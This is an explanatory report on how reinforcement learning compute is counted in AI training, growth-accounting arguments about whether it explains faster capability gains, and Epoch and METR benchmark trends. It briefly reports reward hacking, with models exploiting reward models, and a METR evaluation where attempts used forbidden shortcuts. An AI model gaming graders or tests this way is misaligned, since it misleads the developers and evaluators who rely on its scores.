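# Reinforcement learning compute and the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 and 2025

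## What reinforcement learning post-training is and how its compute is counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, RL follows a much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. For years developers used little computation for RL. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Developers have since scaled up RL very quickly but have seldom published how much computation it takes. Measured AI capability rose faster over the same period. Whether the growth in RL explains this acceleration depends a good deal on what is counted as "training compute".

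### From base model to reasoning model

A language model is first pretrained on a huge body of text. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but has not been trained to answer questions helpfully or to work through a hard problem at length.

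Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. One part of it, supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the process in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first experiment, R1-Zero, applied RL directly to a base model. One training step went like this:

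1. The software drew 32 questions, mostly from mathematics, coding and logic.
2. The model wrote 16 complete attempts at each question, 512 in all. Each attempt, or rollout, could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to 65,536.
3. A rule-based grader scored every rollout. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one; for code it ran the program against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to rollouts that kept the reasoning inside designated tags.
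4. The software compared each rollout with the other 15 attempts at the same question. It subtracted the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's "advantage".
5. It updated the weights, making the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of the others less likely, within limits on how far one update could move the model.

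Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6; the correct ones count for more because they are rarer. Every token in a correct attempt is reinforced equally, whether or not it helped, so it takes many thousands of attempts to separate useful habits from accidental ones. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer. People now call models trained this way reasoning models.

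Earlier RL on language models was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers during RL. This works for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which have no answer key. However, the model in training can find bad answers that the reward model scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. For that reason, DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use preference rewards in the final RL stage of the full R1 model, from a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs labeled by an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people. It limited these rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

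An answer key is harder to game and takes almost no compute to consult, so developers can run the loop for much longer. According to a primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the main condition for RL to work well is that checking takes few resources. A proof assistant can check a proof automatically, whereas a robot arm may need several minutes for each attempt at loading a dishwasher.

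### Why so much of the effort teaches so little

Because attempts are compared within a group, a question contributes nothing to the update if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail. In either case, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The developer has still used compute on 16 long rollouts and learned, at most, that the question was badly chosen.

This gets worse as training goes on, because the model masters more of its questions. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source RL system that discards such questions and samples others until the batch is full, which requires extra attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts a model needs to produce at least one pass and one fail on a task as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, where p is the probability that it passes. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 1 in 2, about 10 at 1 in 10, and about 100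 at 1 in 100.

How much this matters varies from project to project. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project that trained a small model to judge image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) produced no learning signal. Replacing them took 1.87 times as many rollouts and lengthened training by about 40%. The results were better, but the team decided the extra time was too much and stopped replacing them. So two RL runs with the same compute may contain quite different amounts of useful training, depending on how well the developer matched the tasks to the model.

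Even a well-matched RL task yields little information for its length. Toby Ord compares RL with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model learns from every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, learning the next one could convey up to 16 bits, and perhaps 3 bits once the model can already guess most of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most one bit at the end of the whole rollout. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, some 30,000 times less than the 3 bits in pretraining. Ord guesses that long software tasks may need a million tokens per attempt, which would widen the gap another hundredfold.

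A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a pass rate of 1 in 100, it carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is the expected result. The essay *Bits per sample* argues that if each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute, a model that starts with a very low pass rate will spend most of its training where the scores carry almost no information. This is a strong reason to start RL from a good base model.

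This makes the success of RL look puzzling, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses the puzzle. Part of the answer is that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and neither method necessarily comes close to its limit. Graders can also give partial credit. Ord points out that some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly ever is. The information argument therefore can't establish how much capability a given amount of RL compute produces. Ord guesses that RL's inefficiency makes its gains narrower, with deep gains on the tasks developers chose and fewer elsewhere.

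### The counting rules

Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. When a model reads or writes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training on the token also requires a "backward pass", which works out how to change each parameter. It takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the software must compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of every layer. The two passes together take about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out these rules, and most published estimates still use them. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters are counted.

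The rules ignore the compute used to relate each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to the 2020 paper, this is safe as long as the model's width (the size of its internal vectors) exceeds a twelfth of the context length. That means a width of about 80 for a context of 1,000 tokens, about 2,700 for a rollout of 32,000 tokens, and over 80,000 for a million tokens. The simple rules will therefore underestimate the compute used on very long rollouts.

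Pretraining uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token because the text already exists. In RL, the model must first generate the text, which uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on that text then uses another 6. A generated text, or rollout, that the developer discards before training requires only the 2 FLOP for generation.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning makes a convenient example because the run was small and the company published most of the numbers. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, started from Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini had written, then added a short RL stage on mathematics problems. (Strictly, the version with RL is Phi-4-reasoning-plus.) The version they kept had gone through 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. Josh You of Epoch AI turned this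 into an estimate of compute:

- 90 × 64 × 8 = 46,080 rollouts
- 46,080 rollouts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens
- 460 million tokens × 14 billion parameters × 6 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

The factor of 6 covers only the training on each token. Including generation raises the estimate by a third. The training method also penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen reference copy of itself, and running that copy on every rollout adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

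| What the estimate includes | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates only | 6 | 3.9 × 10^19 |
| Updates and generation | 8 | 5.2 × 10^19 |
| Updates, generation and the reference copy | 10 | 6.5 × 10^19 |

The length of the rollouts is a bigger uncertainty than any of this. You's tentative estimate of the average, 10,000 tokens, came from the visual midpoint of a graph. If every rollout had reached the limit of 31,744 tokens, each total would be about three times as large.

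By any of these counts, the RL stage used very little compute, under 0.01% of pretraining by You's estimate, yet its 90 steps raised the AIME score by more than 10%. But the reasoning model also depended on training beyond those 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The fine-tuning before RL covered 16 billion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6-FLOP rule, roughly 35 times the RL compute. The fine-tuning examples came from o3-mini, itself a reasoning model, and Microsoft's calculation doesn't include the compute used to train it.

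RL uses more chip time per FLOP than pretraining because it spends much of its time generating text, which keeps chips less busy. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5 to 20% (its appendix gives 1 to 10% for RL). A FLOP of RL may therefore cost a few times as much as a FLOP of pretraining.

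### What "training compute" usually leaves out

The habit of equating training compute with pretraining compute dates from when pretraining accounted for nearly all of it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, includes a table of "total compute" for various models, calculated by multiplying parameters, training tokens and FLOP per parameter per token. Pretraining still made up 90 to 99% of the total when the EU's AI Act was being drafted, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Epoch's database uses the same formula where developers give no figure, and its methods guide, *Estimation*, puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Epoch aims to add pretraining and post-training together, but if a developer doesn't disclose its RL compute, outsiders have only the pretraining figure to work with.

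For this report, RL compute is the most important omission from training compute figures, which often leave out supervised fine-tuning too. A third omission is the compute used to generate training data with other models. Microsoft had a stronger model write much of the training text for the original Phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

Experiment compute, which developers use for trial runs to decide how to do the final one, is even larger. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. FLOP counts exclude human work. People had to write, collect or check the 72,401 mathematics problems from which Microsoft drew its RL tasks, and the simulated environments in which AI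 agents practise take far more labour.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use another method to count compute toward the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk". Developers must include post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they discard. If a model writes 100 samples and 10 go into training, all 100 count. Developers can leave out experiments run only to learn from the results, the training of reward models, and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs a new model learns from. Under these rules, Microsoft would count the compute o3-mini used to write the examples, but not the compute used to train o3-mini.

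Did AI developers get better after 2024 at turning computation and other inputs into capability, or did they add a large input that the usual figures miss? If they did both, how much of the apparent acceleration came from each?

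## How an uncounted input can make returns look as if they rose

In the 1950s economists found that national output had grown much faster than the labour and machinery that went into it. They studied the gap with growth accounting, which subtracts the growth of the inputs from the growth of output. The remainder, called the residual, includes the effects of better technology and of any inputs that nobody counted.

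*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually estimate progress in AI methods. They take the growth in capability, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. If their figures for training compute leave out RL, they attribute the gains from RL compute to better algorithms too.

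### The residual

For an economy with two inputs, the formula is:

growth of output = capital's weight × growth of capital + labour's weight × growth of labour + residual

An input's weight, or elasticity, is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. The economist Robert Solow derived the formula in 1957 from a curve that links inputs to output. Hulten (2009) explains in *Growth Accounting* that extra capital or labour moves the economy along this curve, while the residual measures a shift of the curve itself.

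The equivalent for AI, with two kinds of training compute, is:

growth of capability = pretraining's weight × growth of pretraining compute + RL's weight × growth of RL compute + residual

An analyst who only has the pretraining figure ends up with the RL term inside the residual:

measured residual = true residual + RL's weight × growth of RL compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability against training compute and defines software progress as a leftward shift of the curve. Better software causes this shift because a developer then needs less compute for the same capability. But if the horizontal axis leaves out RL compute, a developer who uses more of it also shifts the curve to the left, even without better software.

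The size of the error depends on the missing input's weight and growth rate, not its absolute size. Training compute figures have left out experiment compute and human labour for years. As long as these inputs grow at a steady rate, they inflate the residual by a steady amount, so progress in methods looks faster than it is but doesn't seem to speed up. RL compute could better explain an apparent acceleration because its growth changed abruptly, from almost nothing to tenfold within months.

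Economists have had to make similar corrections. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) gives the example of schooling. If workers are becoming better educated but economists count only the number of workers, the residual comes out too high. The remedy is to count college-educated workers as a separate kind of labour with its own weight. *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* (Griliches, 1998) reports that the pioneers of growth accounting were embarrassed by their large residuals, and that one of them called the residual "a measure of our ignorance".

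### Three ways to count RL compute

An analyst who counts RL must still decide how much weight to give it. An invented example shows how much this choice matters.

A hypothetical developer releases four models in a row. Each uses 100 units of pretraining compute, but RL compute rises from 1 unit to 10, then 100, then 1,000. Each model scores 8 points higher than the one before on a capability scale. From long experience, the developer knows that ten times as much pretraining compute adds 10 points. It also knows that, before RL, better methods added about 2 points per model.

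If the analyst ignores RL, the counted inputs haven't grown, so all 8 points go into the residual. Methods then seem to be improving four times as fast as they used to.

The simplest correction is to add the FLOP together. Total compute then rises from 101 units to 110, then 200, then 1,100, or by factors of 1.09, 1.82 and 5.5. At 10 points per tenfold increase, this growth explains 0.4, 2.6 and 7.4 points.

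Economists would normally weight the growth of RL compute by its share of cost, averaging the share at the start and end of each step. If every FLOP costs the same, RL's share of cost is 1% for the first model, then 9%, 50% and 91%. The average shares for the three steps are about 5%, 30% and 70%, so the tenfold rises in RL compute explain 0.5, 3.0 and 7.0 points. This is almost the same answer as before, because at equal prices a share of cost is also a share of FLOP. The answers differ if RL is more expensive per FLOP, as it probably is. If it is three times as expensive, the rises explain 1.3, 4.9 and 8.6 points by the cost method, and the last figure is more than the entire gain in that step.

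The remaining option is to treat RL compute as a separate input and measure its effect. The developer could give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of RL and test them. If ten times as much RL compute adds 6 points, then RL accounts for 6 points at every step.

| Rise in RL compute | Residual if RL is ignored | Residual after adding FLOP | Residual after weighting by cost (equal prices) | Residual after using the measured effect |
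|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 to 100 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In this example, methods add a steady 2 points throughout. While RL compute is small, adding its FLOP or weighting it by cost removes hardly any of the apparent acceleration. Someone who counted it either way would still conclude that methods had started to improve nearly four times as fast, and then, two models later, that progress in methods had almost stopped.

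RL compute accounts for the apparent acceleration in this example because the example assumes the size of its effect. If ten times as much RL compute added only 3 points, the residual would be 5 points at each step, and methods really would have improved faster. The accounting can't show which number is right.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured such an effect in a small setting. They pretrained models on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. Over the range they studied, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a roughly fixed amount to the share of puzzles a model solved on its first attempt. This trend approximates the middle of an S-shaped curve, so it can't continue forever. The gain from each tenfold increase was also larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining. Some of the gain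 from RL therefore depends on both inputs, and an accounting formula has no unique way to divide it between them.

One could try to estimate RL's weight from the models that companies have released, without running the experiments. Economists sometimes do the equivalent by regressing output growth on input growth, which avoids any assumption about prices. Barro points out that this method credits an input with any unobserved technical change that happens at the same time, and that errors in measuring an input distort its estimated effect. Both problems seem severe for RL, because developers scaled it up while also improving their data and letting models think for longer, and outsiders mostly have to guess how much compute they used.

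### Why a small bill can hide a large effect

Weighting by cost is a sensible default in a mature business. If the last $1,000 spent on RL adds more capability than the last $1,000 spent on pretraining, a firm that wants the most capability for its money will move spending from pretraining to RL until the last $1,000 adds the same amount in both. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its share of the combined effect, so the spending shares can be used as weights. Cunningham and colleagues prove this for a firm that minimises its costs, assuming that doubling every input doubles the output. Barro calls the equivalent assumption for a whole economy "key" and shows that the residual is wrong when that assumption fails.

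In the invented example it fails badly. With 1 unit of RL and 100 units of pretraining, a small addition of compute does about 60 times as much good in RL as in pretraining. The developer ought to keep shifting resources until it has 60 units of RL for every 100 of pretraining, or 37.5% of the total. Until then, RL's share of cost understates its relative weight, and beyond that point the share overstates it. (Cost shares only settle how the inputs weigh against each other. The table also assumes that ten times as much of everything adds 10 points, whereas in the example it would really add 16. This is a second reason the cost method explains too little at first.)

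The chess study gives a rough idea of what a balanced split between pretraining and RL might look like. Shen and colleagues used their fitted equations to simulate many ways of dividing a fixed compute budget. The best share for RL was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, and it rose with the total budget. It also depended on the goal. If a puzzle counted as solved when any of 16 attempts succeeded, extra compute was often better used for pretraining. These percentages shouldn't be applied to a frontier language model, which is thousands of times larger and does much more than play chess. Still, the first reasoning models are thought to have had an RL share of around 1%, which looks low by comparison.

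Cunningham and colleagues partly defend cost shares. They argue that even if a firm isn't minimising its costs, its spending reflects what it believes about the value of each input, so the shares still carry information. This seems right for an input the firm has used for years, but less convincing for RL in 2024. OpenAI appears to have raised RL compute tenfold in the four months between releasing o1 and o3, which suggests it didn't regard the earlier level as correct. A developer in that position may want to spend far more but lack suitable tasks or reliable graders, or may not yet know how to run the training at a larger scale. In that case, its spending mostly reflects how far it has managed to scale RL.

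### Discovering a method and scaling it up

Growth accounting can handle a rise in RL compute from 1 unit to 10, but not from 0 to 1, because growth from zero has no finite rate. The arrival of a new method therefore has to be counted under another term in the accounts.

It is fair to count the discovery that RL with automatic graders can teach a language model to reason at length as better technique, because a developer who knows this can build a better model from the same total compute. The discovery raises the level of capability once. Running the same method with ten times the compute, and then ten times more, is growth in an input.

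In practice, the gains from scaling up RL are hard to separate from the gains from improving it, because developers do both at once. For example, discarding questions that every attempt gets right yields more learning from the same compute, so that gain belongs in the residual. A very long run may only be possible because someone found a way to keep the training stable. It is also unclear where discovering a method ends and scaling it up begins. One could draw the line at the first small run that works, but what counts as "small" is a matter of choice.

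Published estimates often combine the effect of a new technique with the effect of the compute used with it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* treats reasoning training as an algorithmic innovation and estimates how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. This compute-equivalent gain was on the order of 10 times on three science and mathematics benchmarks. It is a useful measure of the overall improvement, but it combines technique in the strict sense, which is only the idea, with the RL compute that went into o1 and the extra compute o1 uses when it thinks before answering.

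The same confusion can arise without RL. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the extrapolated efficiency gains in pretraining between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better rule for balancing model size against training text. Both changes help large models more than small ones, so they became more valuable as compute grew. Measured "algorithmic progress" could therefore continue from year to year with few new ideas.

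Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is the training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. As long as T is smaller than A, capability is T squared, so tripling the compute raises capability ninefold. An analyst who divides capability by compute will conclude that algorithms became three times better, although A never changed. RL may behave a little like this, since more pretraining made RL more productive in the chess study.

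Uncounted investment can also distort the timing of measured growth. Learning to use a new technology takes work that the accounts tend to leave out. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models what happens when firms make large investments of this kind. Measured productivity growth is too low at first, because firms are using resources to build something that isn't counted as output. It is too high later, when the investments pay off but aren't counted as inputs. After correcting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, the paper finds that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. If AI developers spent years researching RL before it improved their released models, measured AI progress may likewise have been slightly understated before 2024 and overstated afterwards.

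### A temporary acceleration from a low base

Together, these points suggest that the recent speed-up, roughly a doubling according to benchmark records, won't last. On this view, developers found an almost unused input and multiplied it many times over at little cost, but will soon be unable to do so again. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the early stage as a "crossover point" at which a new method makes big gains quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI worked out the implication for growth rates a few months later, and Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument.

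Ord starts from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On the AIME mathematics test, using 100 times more inference compute typically raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a gain roughly half as large, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Earlier studies had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 100 times more pretraining, which is the typical increase from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord therefore concludes that a gain equivalent to one such step would require about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

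Developers could afford the first million-fold increase in RL compute because RL began so small. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL had already grown by about that much while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by a million. Ord's illustration uses the same growth factors as the invented example above. If the step from o1 to o3 took total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, then a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only 9%. Developers got the early gains, in Ord's words, "for free". Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by nearly 10.

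The exchange rate in this argument is uncertain. It combines a slope read from one company's charts, mostly for one mathematics test, with estimates of a different trade-off from older systems, and Ord calls the result an educated guess. At that rate, ten times more RL compute would be worth about 2.2 times more pretraining. In the invented example, that would add 3.3 points rather than the 6 I assumed, leaving more than half of each 8-point gain unexplained. If RL scales as badly as Ord thinks, it can account for a large acceleration only because RL compute grew tenfold so many times in a short period.

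You's version needs fewer assumptions. Suppose RL compute grows tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Once RL makes up a large part of training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total. Its growth must fall from three tenfold increases a year to about 0.6. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of progress, RL's contribution to annual progress falls by 80%, however large that amount is. But You cautions that most of the improvement in reasoning models may have come from better data or algorithms, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slows.

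### Isn't a cheap and powerful input just higher returns?

One can accept all of this arithmetic and still object to calling RL a "hidden input", because a developer with a fixed budget could build a much better model in 2025 than in 2023. If Ord's exchange rate is right, developers got the equivalent of 100 times more pretraining for at most twice the training compute, which is arguably a rise in returns.

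A short version of this reply appears in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. One commenter listed reasoning training among the reasons the post might overstate algorithmic progress. A respondent compared it to the adoption of the transformer, which nobody would subtract, and wrote "that's algorithmic progress for ya". The respondent allowed that longer thinking might be different, since it may only swap training compute for compute when the model is used.

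I think the reply is correct about the past. Capability per unit of total training compute did rise, and the models remain better even if RL never grows again. But that is the average return on all compute spent so far. The low-base argument is about the return on the next unit of compute, which falls as RL becomes a normal part of the budget. Someone who extrapolates the 2025 rate of progress is using evidence about the average return to predict the return on additional compute.

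The disagreement about the future then depends on how often developers find another cheap input. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* says that scaling up RL probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend, but was not a break as large as deep learning itself. If gains of that size occur regularly, they are part of the ordinary trend, and running out of cheap RL need not slow progress much.

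Internal coding by AI may already be another uncounted input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to this work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of the figure for research effort they use to calibrate their model of AI research, partly because the input's share of spending is unknown and probably still low. That is reasonable given the data, but leaving out RL in the same way made it nearly invisible in 2024.

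## What benchmark records show about the speed of progress after 2024

Growth accounting requires a measure of output, but AI capability has no natural one. Researchers mostly use two substitutes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Progress on both measures sped up during 2024, though estimates of when and by how much differ.

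### How the two scales work

No single benchmark covers several years of progress well, because early models fail nearly everything on a hard test and later models pass nearly everything on an easy one. Epoch therefore needs to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI likens the method to chess ratings, with a rating for each model and another for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

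expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that level. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of programming problems, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model therefore needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

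Epoch's software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

METR's scale has a more familiar unit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

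log-odds of success = a − b × log2(task length)

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. The log-odds of success are zero at that length, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). In METR's first set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

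The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, because agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The human times are less reliable than they seem, since Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated or still fitted a straight line on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML alone. On a logarithmic scale, a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line, so it counts as accelerating only if the doublings come closer together.

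Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can match old data closely and still predict badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the early models and measured its error in predicting models from the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one data point each time, until no data remained. The conclusions held under four ways of choosing the data, including one that kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

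On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a single straight line did worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their line then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for non-reasoning models.

That is good evidence of an acceleration but weaker evidence about its shape. Several of the upward curves predicted nearly as well, so the speed-up may have been gradual. The test also involves some hindsight, because by 2026 reasoning models were the obvious place to split the data, and the person choosing which curves to try could see the later scores even though the curves were fitted without them.

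WeirdML is the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their RL training on this unusual setup. If so, the result fits Ord's guess that RL's gains are narrow. But it counts slightly against the simplest RL explanation, because WeirdML consists of programming problems that a computer can score, which is the kind of work RL is supposed to help with. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

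In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI comparison with newer models. The best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend line runs through ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line runs through thirteen, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

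The two lines overlap for less than six months. Epoch counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so comparing the lines is close to a before-and-after comparison. It can't show that non-reasoning models would have continued at 6 points a year.

METR's figures point the same way. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports these doubling times for the best models:

| Period of model releases | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
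|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for pre-2023 models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two scales agree fairly well. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch launched the index. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 130 days, and 6 points a year to one every ten months. But the choice of tasks affects the trend. METR's revised task set lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR gives no margin of error for the trend since 2024.

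In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been a reasonable case that much more RL would bring time horizons of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about a quarter of that. The post estimated that horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was therefore perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps.

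Since then METR has had trouble measuring the best models. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its 228 tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts that used forbidden shortcuts. The result was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

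### A break five months before the first reasoning model

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, makes the RL explanation harder to accept. To find when the ECI record began rising at a different rate, Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that had set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

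If the April date for the bend in the ECI is right, reasoning models can't have started the speed-up, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until 12 September 2024. The 90% confidence interval for the date is wide, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but it ends more than three weeks before that release. In METR's data, the estimated date is later, October 2024, and the acceleration is smaller, at 40%.

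But the method tends to put the date too early. The two lines have to meet, so they can't represent a jump. If the record jumps and then climbs faster, the steeper line has to start some months before the jump to reach the later scores.

The September 2026 figures indicate roughly how large this effect could be. The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, it would meet the other line 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. So this method could date the change months before o1-preview even if nothing unusual had happened until its release. The confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because Epoch calculated it by refitting the same pair of connected lines to resampled data.

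One of the 17 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also seems to have the wrong date. The earlier dataset lists it once, with 132.3 points in May 2024. The newer one lists two versions, with 127.2 points for the May version and 132.7 for the September version. The old entry apparently combines the September score with the May date. This would make the record rise too soon and move the estimated bend earlier, though one model probably doesn't explain the whole five months.

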